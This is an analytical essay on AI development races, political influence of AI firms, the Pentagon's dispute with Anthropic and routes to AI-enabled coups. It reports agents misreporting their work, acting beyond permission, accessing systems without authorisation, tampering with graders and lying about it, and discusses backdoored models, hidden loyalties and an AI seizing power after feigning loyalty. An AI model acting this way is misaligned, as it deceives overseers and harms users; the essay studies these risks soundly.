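With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it cuts its precautions to win or stays behind. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead as large as the enmity would allow complete safety.

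More teams usually mean a smaller lead. Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is then *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* = 1, that is 0.33 for two teams, 0.17 for five and 0.05 for twenty. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
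|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the enmity between them (*e*) and on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners (*μ*). If skill matters much more (*μ* = 5, with *e* = 0.5), five teams run a 1.3 percent risk when they know only their own capabilities and a 22 percent risk when they know everyone's. Two teams that know only their own capabilities would run a 3 percent risk. Adding teams lowers the risk in this case because only weak teams cut corners,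 and a weak team rarely beats four others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and assumes that every precaution slows development. Real precautions often improve the product as well. If they slowed the leader only half as much, the same algebra would let it choose twice as much safety, 0.8 instead of 0.4 in the first example. Reducing the slowdown therefore helps as much as a longer lead, and doesn't require any developer to fall behind.

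### Luck, time and warnings

In the original model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of races between states, a parameter called "decisiveness", *m*, determines how much a small lead matters. A competitor that is 0.2 ahead, after subtracting what it spends on safety, wins 55 percent of the time if *m* = 1 and 98 percent if *m* = 20. When decisiveness is low, and luck therefore matters a lot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because competitors who discover that they are far apart relax. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge is more dangerous, because competitors who discover that they are close cut corners to win.

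The current race among AI companies looks fairly indecisive, because they keep overtaking one another and a company that falls behind can still sell its next model. Recursive self-improvement could change that by making a lead of a few weeks permanent. Openness about capabilities is therefore probably safer now than it would be at the very end of the race.

A large lead does not always make a rival more cautious either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, the follower avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the rivals are very hostile. A follower that would otherwise be certain to lose may prefer to take the risk.

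Companies can also respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, while restraint is the stable outcome if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

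Two evenly matched firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if the yearly risk from racing exceeds (1 − *g*) times the yearly profit growth that racing would bring. If racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and *g* is a half, the threshold is 5 percent. Firms that cared only about profit would therefore prefer to race at a 4 percent yearly risk, or about one chance in three over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms ignore all harm to others, so companies with any concern for the public should stop racing at a lower risk.

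Fudenberg and Koh's result on information contradicts the older model's. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the older model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it uses information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation that embedded evaluators would address, in which companies have promised to slow down and want to know whether the others are doing so.

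A developer's safety warning can speed up its rivals. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it both warned defenders and advertised a technical advance. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can prove a danger exists but knows a competitor will read the warning as news of progress. In the model, developers with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they have the most to lose. Over a wide range of conditions, doubling the reward for warnings doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the competitor accelerate, so the number of accelerations quadruples.

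Warnings can still be worthwhile. A developer whose only gain from a warning is a lower risk of a shared accident will warn only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A confidential channel can also reduce how often public warnings provoke a rival. Ding acknowledges that nobody can show that Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

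### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a simplified race. In each round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

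The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regressions, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe response.

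The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, players who were behind played unsafely more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions and not significant in the other. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were behind appear to have played unsafely less often. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness than that being behind makes them reckless. Its participants were also playing a short game with no safety teams or regulators, and no one else's life was at stake.

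### More developers, more chances for a mistake

The number of developers matters even if none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge a project's value independently. If the project is harmful and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

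1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each actor independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five actors and 88 percent with twenty. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century, and a release by one landowner, who thought a few would do little harm, was enough to start an infestation.

The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and use similar methods, so many of their mistakes are probably shared. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 10 percent, so for real developers it is probably between 10 and 41 percent.

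Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should allow for this by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one of their examples, an actor should demand a much larger expected benefit before acting when four people could act than when only one could. A company racing for profit has little reason to do this voluntarily.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of five people could block a good project, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 41 percent of the time. Independent action can prevent too much caution from stopping good projects. If any of the five could go ahead alone, and each had an even chance of rejecting the project, it would still go ahead 97 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a favourable view of acting alone. That view is easier to defend for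 ordinary inventions than for a project that could kill everyone, because people can abandon a bad invention.

The race model and the unilateralist's curse both imply that fewer developers would be safer, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But each remaining developer would then hold more power. A single developer would have no competitive pressure to cut corners, but its customers and staff could not leave for a rival. Spreading the technology among many developers reduces that power, but it adds competitive pressure and makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger.

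A shared rule could ease this dilemma. If twenty developers needed one regulator's approval, and the regulator was wrong as often as each of them, the chance of a mistaken approval would be 10 percent instead of 88 percent, and the developers would still compete for customers. The regulator would be the powerful body that Howard warned about, but legislators and courts could overrule it more easily than they could a private monopoly.

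### Fast releases and a shelved model

The leading developers move fast. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, has reports dated between 10 and 18 November on five Google DeepMind and OpenAI models. The race model predicts this pace, but the pace does not prove carelessness. Several small updates may be easier to test than one large jump, and a release date does not show how long the testing took.

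On 28 September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

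Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

Scrapping a finished model costs money and gives competitors an opening, so these decisions count against the claim that no company will slow down under pressure. But OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, since it had only just launched GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation. The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who want to know what an agent has done with their files. The case shows that safety staff at OpenAI can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that the company would give up much to protect people who are not its customers.

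### Investors and a weaker promise

Selling shares to the public could make restraint harder, because shareholders can compare a company's growth with its competitors' every quarter. Anthropic's experience has been more encouraging so far, since its share price rose when it delayed its next model. The offering also forced Anthropic to be more open, giving it a strong reason to correct its statement about how much AI was speeding up its research, because a company that misleads investors in a share filing can face lawsuits and penalties.

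OpenAI has delayed its own stock offering, which postpones pressure from public shareholders. It still needs a great deal of money from investors, because it planned to spend far more on compute in 2026 than it was earning at the end of 2025. The delay is also weak evidence of caution about AI, since companies put off share sales for many financial reasons.

The clearest case of competition weakening a commitment is Anthropic's 2023 pledge to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

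This is close to the race model, in which only a team with a lead can be safe without falling behind. Kaplan's reasoning is sensible for one company, but if all five leading developers adopted the same policy, the promise would bind at most one of them at a time. When they are only months apart, each could also plausibly deny that it was leading. Anthropic has since paused some work without waiting for its competitors, so it has still shown restraint under the weaker promise, but outsiders now have less to hold it to.

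### Which companies' agents cheat?

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is called reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which the testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing boundaries to finish it. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

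| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This fits the idea that followers cut more corners than leaders, but it could also be because leaders have more money and staff to spend on the problem. Google has plenty of both, yet it made models with cheating rates of 8 and 63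 percent. A company's general attitude to safety cannot explain a difference that large between its own products.

The figures measure how a model behaves, which depends only partly on how careful its developer was. OpenAI has the lowest rate less than five months after its agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. It may have worked hard to reduce cheating because of that embarrassment, which would suggest that companies do improve after public failures. Customers also dislike agents that fake their work, so even a selfish company would want to fix this fault.

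Safeguards against misuse are a better test of whether developers care about people other than their customers, because most customers gain nothing when a model refuses to help with a biological weapon. A single attempt to get such help got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2 percent of the time. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4 and 5.7 percent. OpenAI does better here too, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the best and worst cheating rates.

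Results also depend heavily on the test. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most denied it when asked. Those were earlier models, so some of the improvement since then may be real. Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks still matter, since Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios could behave differently when the task is harder or the prize is larger.

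### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see pressures that benchmarks don't measure. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI called it a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers' raising safety concerns.

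The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied to OpenAI's safety committees in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they write that OpenAI was still making up its rules for that work. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about limits on AI designs that people cannot monitor. They say that senior staff supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. They write that she had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

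They ask three things of OpenAI: that it keep its promise to admit outside auditors, that it preserve researchers' ability to monitor its models, and that it set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety groups. The second request concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers read for signs of deception. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called this ability to monitor models "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". A company might adopt a design that hides a model's reasoning if it made the model more capable, and its competitors would then feel pressure to follow. Balesni's negotiations aimed to prevent that race.

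The public statements do not show who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and people who work on safety can break legitimate rules. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they do not know which rule the person broke. The dispute also shows how competition can hinder outside safety checks, an effect the race model leaves out. Outside experts need detailed information to check a company's safety, and the more valuable that information is to competitors, the more reluctant the company will be to share it.

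David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The cancelled release supports OpenAI's reply, but Robinson was well placed to see how the company weighed safety against speed. Both could be right if OpenAI stops for problems that its tests detect but gives its staff too little time to look for others.

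### Who can overrule the executives?

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that are supposed to protect their missions from investors. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But when the restructuring took place, the foundation and the business had mostly the same directors, so a foundation veto would largely have meant directors overruling themselves.

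Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than directors who own shares. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

Neither body is publicly known to have overruled its company's executives to put safety ahead of profit. The nearest case is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023, but the board did not cite any particular danger as its reason. The researchers and managers who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not need the foundation to intervene.

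The structures may be useful even if they have never vetoed a plan, since executives may drop plans they expect to be vetoed. But outsiders can't tell whether a board has issued no vetoes because executives respect it or because it never objects. The trust and the foundation could help outsiders judge by reporting how often they asked for changes and whether the companies agreed. OpenAI's committee has a chance to show its independence now, because the dismissed researchers addressed their letter to it.

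### Have good practices spread?

According to the race-to-the-top argument, competitors will copy a careful company. Published safety policies are the best example. Anthropic published one in September 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. The policies spread quickly, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish such policies, and California has since made them compulsory for large developers.

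More demanding commitments have spread less reliably, and Anthropic has weakened its own promise to pause. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Its conditions included announcing the change publicly and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, another developer's weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

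Embedded evaluators are a newer test of whether competition makes developers less careful. According to Korbak and colleagues, Amodei proposed on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do so the same day. This could be the start of a race to the top, but a company has copied a practice only once it carries it out. The three researchers were worried enough about Altman's promise to put it first among their requests.

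## Could a lead in AI turn into lasting political power?

Frontier developers already influence governments as other large companies do, by lobbying officials and funding election campaigns. They gain a less familiar kind of influence when governments rely on their models, or when developers choose who may use a powerful new one. At the extreme, a few people might use AI to seize control of a country without anyone else's cooperation.

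### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to a record $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These are small sums for such companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning more than $2.22 million an hour.

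Far more money went into the midterm elections of November 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

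The AI industry has two rival political networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition may matter little, because the nonprofit can still spend other donors' money on campaigns.

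AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The table shows some of the closest or most expensive races, with figures from Sataua.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
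| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Singer lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
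| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat of Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, may be less of a success for Leading the Future than it looks. The network then mostly avoided close races. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

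Some of the money may have backfired. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favoured faster AI adoption. That figure means little unless we know how many winning Republicans had similar records, and Democrats took control of Congress for many reasons. The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on data centres directly.

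Money therefore bought little in races where voters were paying attention. It probably has more influence on questions few voters follow, such as how a bill defines a frontier model. A super PAC can also influence legislators who merely fear that it will spend against them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks expensive losses have made legislators less afraid of the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, on which AI donors modelled theirs. Secrecy could protect AI donors from a backlash next time. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes how the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

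### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that relies on a private company's AI model gives that company some say over what the government can do. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025 and later decided that the company had too much say.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep untrustworthy technology out of government systems. The Pentagon then ordered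 staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The Pentagon's reasons were partly about control. Anthropic could change its models' guardrails and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Officials wrote that they doubted the software would keep working if the company objected to a mission. Anthropic replied that the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

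Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the narrower law. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic in its unrelated business. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why. The judges did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs, not for a supplier that openly enforces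 its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force.

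For now, the state is clearly stronger than the company. But the Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic because other developers sell models that are nearly as good. If one company had been two years ahead of everyone else, the Pentagon would have found its terms much harder to refuse.

Both sides had a reasonable complaint. Few people want a chief executive to decide how an army fights, or a government to have an unrestricted tool for watching its citizens. Congress could address both complaints by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that those limits would not depend on a supplier's contract.

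### Who gets the best model first

A developer also exercises power when it keeps a model from the public and selects a few organisations to use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system. Through Project Glasswing, the company let about a dozen launch partners use the model, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, along with some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws before criminals had similar tools.

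The programme had a good public purpose, and its benefits spread well beyond the partners. When Apple fixes a security flaw in its operating system, for example, everyone who installs the update is safer. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped attackers too.

Even so, Anthropic, a private company, decided whose systems would get this protection first. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were also among its largest investors. A small hospital with its own old software, or a foreign government, depended on the partners to fix the products it used. Anthropic's decisions may all have been sensible, but no legislature had set rules for them, and an excluded organisation had nowhere to appeal.

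The advantage was also temporary, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months in cyber skills. Selective access would matter more if the lead were longer, or if the model were most useful for attack. A company that quietly gave one political party or one army a much better hacking tool would benefit no one else. Glasswing was public, so outsiders could argue about who should have been on the list, which they could not do if a developer kept a model secret.

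### Why seizing power takes many people

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked those most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward to include AI companies, since he runs one. These companies own or control vast computing power, know best how to use their models and talk to huge numbers of people every day. He ranked them below governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He wanted the public to watch how AI companies govern themselves.

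The most detailed study of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought researches how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. The report covers systems far more capable than the models of 2025, which would surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and each group can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. Legislators got into the building and voted against the decree within three hours, and Yoon withdrew it before morning.

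A society is safer when seizing power takes many people, because any of them might refuse or warn someone. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent. Real soldiers' choices are far from independent because they watch one another, and a coup can succeed with a few battalions if everyone else expects it to. But in an established democracy, most soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution, which makes joining a plot look hopeless.

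AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A ruler with automated weapons would not need to persuade soldiers, and automated offices would keep running through a general strike. Dictators today often fall because their generals or officials turn against them. Davidson and his co-authors think a regime that relied on AI might last because its rulers could later replace their own supporters as well.

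### Three routes around human refusal

AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, because people would demand that military and government systems obey the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can make a respectable argument for obedient machines. Engineers might build a system to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first when they conflict, and nobody may notice the gap until a president gives an illegal order. A war or other emergency would make it easier to rush such a system into use. Inside a company, managers might similarly reject ethical limits on an AI system that does engineering because the limits slow down its work.

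The loyalty could instead be hidden, so that the system appeared to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. The behaviour was crude and had an obvious trigger, so it was much simpler than a loyalty that could guide a model through years of government work. Today it would also be difficult for one executive to plant such a loyalty in a major model, because many employees take part in training and might notice. If AI did most of that work, fewer people would be able to notice, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty to the next.

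A few people might also have capabilities that nobody else could match. The rising cost of training could reduce the number of frontier developers, and the first company to automate research could gain a sudden advantage. Access could narrow within a company too. Security rules might keep the most dangerous models from ordinary staff but not from the chief executive, and a company that no longer needed human researchers would have fewer people with a reason to use them. When the report came out in April 2025, American companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. California has since improved on this modestly by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

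Each of these risks makes the others worse. An executive with obedient AI researchers could order them to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, and an executive with the best models could hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker models. The report's most worrying cases therefore begin inside an AI company, long before a military buys its products.

### Replacing the missing checks

Most of the remedies in Forethought's report are meant to recreate the checks that human staff now provide. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and would write the same limits into government contracts. Independent teams would examine models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. Security systems would prevent even senior executives from secretly using a model without its safeguards.

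The Pentagon dispute shows how hard one of these remedies could be to carry out. Anthropic put limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into its contract, and the government excluded its products. If the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers will be more reluctant to insist on such terms. The ruling also raises the question of who should decide when a machine refuses an order, which the remedies do not fully settle. A soldier who refuses an illegal order uses their own judgement, whereas a machine's refusal reflects rules that somebody wrote. Whoever writes those rules gains a share of military power, so the rules should be public and require legislators' approval.

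The report recommends that governments oversee frontier developers more closely and bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an automated force, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would leave two-thirds of the force able to resist. This works only if the three build on different models, because systems adapted from the same model would share any hidden loyalty in it.

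Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. Courts, legislative committees and outside auditors could have access, under strict security, to models as strong as those the president or a chief executive uses. Without comparable AI, a legislature might be unable to tell whether it was being outmanoeuvred. The public would not need the same access, so developers could still keep hacking and weapons skills away from criminals.

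The report concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. But embedded evaluators and published rules would make the removal visible while people could still object. They would also deter leaders who would seize power only if given an easy chance.

### What stands in the way

A company that tried to seize power would face a state with police, soldiers and control over the electricity supply to its data centres. Hegseth took only a few days to declare Anthropic's products a security risk, and the company responded by going to court. The state's power is a strong argument against a coup by a chief executive acting alone, but a weak one against a coup by a president or a general, who would use that power to carry it out. Amodei's ranking, which places companies below governments, fits this better than the popular image of a technology billionaire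 taking over the world.

The spread of AI is another obstacle. A plotter gains much less from a powerful model if opponents have one that is nearly as good, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. But if automated research made progress five times as fast for everyone, a lead of the same number of months would be five times as large a gap in capability. The most dangerous models might also never leave the company that built them.

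Keeping leads short still helps a great deal, because two of the three routes require armies or governments to have adopted AI widely. Buying, testing and installing military systems takes years. Factories would also have to build robots that can fully replace soldiers, which do not yet exist in useful numbers. A company six months ahead would probably lose its lead before anyone had automated enough of an army to matter. A short lead could still be dangerous if it produced a decisive advantage in hacking or weapons design within months, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

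Those who seize power with AI might also fail to keep it. Developers cannot reliably control today's models, and Forethought's report warns that an AI that only pretended to be loyal could help with a coup and then take power from the plotter. This risk would deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might not believe it, just as reckless developers might not believe warnings about losing control. If a coup went ahead, everyone else would suffer whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

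None of these obstacles makes a coup impossible, and there is no good way to calculate how likely one is. A head of state with obedient automated forces could stage a coup even if no company had a long lead in AI, so rules for military AI do much more to prevent that kind of coup than competition among developers does.

### One government project or several private ones

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their leading AI efforts into one government-controlled project, often comparing it to the Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission recommended such a project for general AI in November 2024. A month later, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared the idea with leaving development to several companies.

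| Issue | For one project | For several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | No rival companies to beat | Regulation can limit racing, and companies may compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could extend the lead and leave time to pause | China may respond by merging its own efforts and speeding up |
| Protecting model weights | Government-grade security and fewer sites to defend | A less tempting target than one huge project |
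| Concentration of power | Government could design in checks from the start | Rivals can expose abuses and compete to serve the public |

A single American project would reduce racing among domestic developers, as the race model implies, though teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is much less certain. A longer American lead would allow a longer pause at the most dangerous moment, but a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop.

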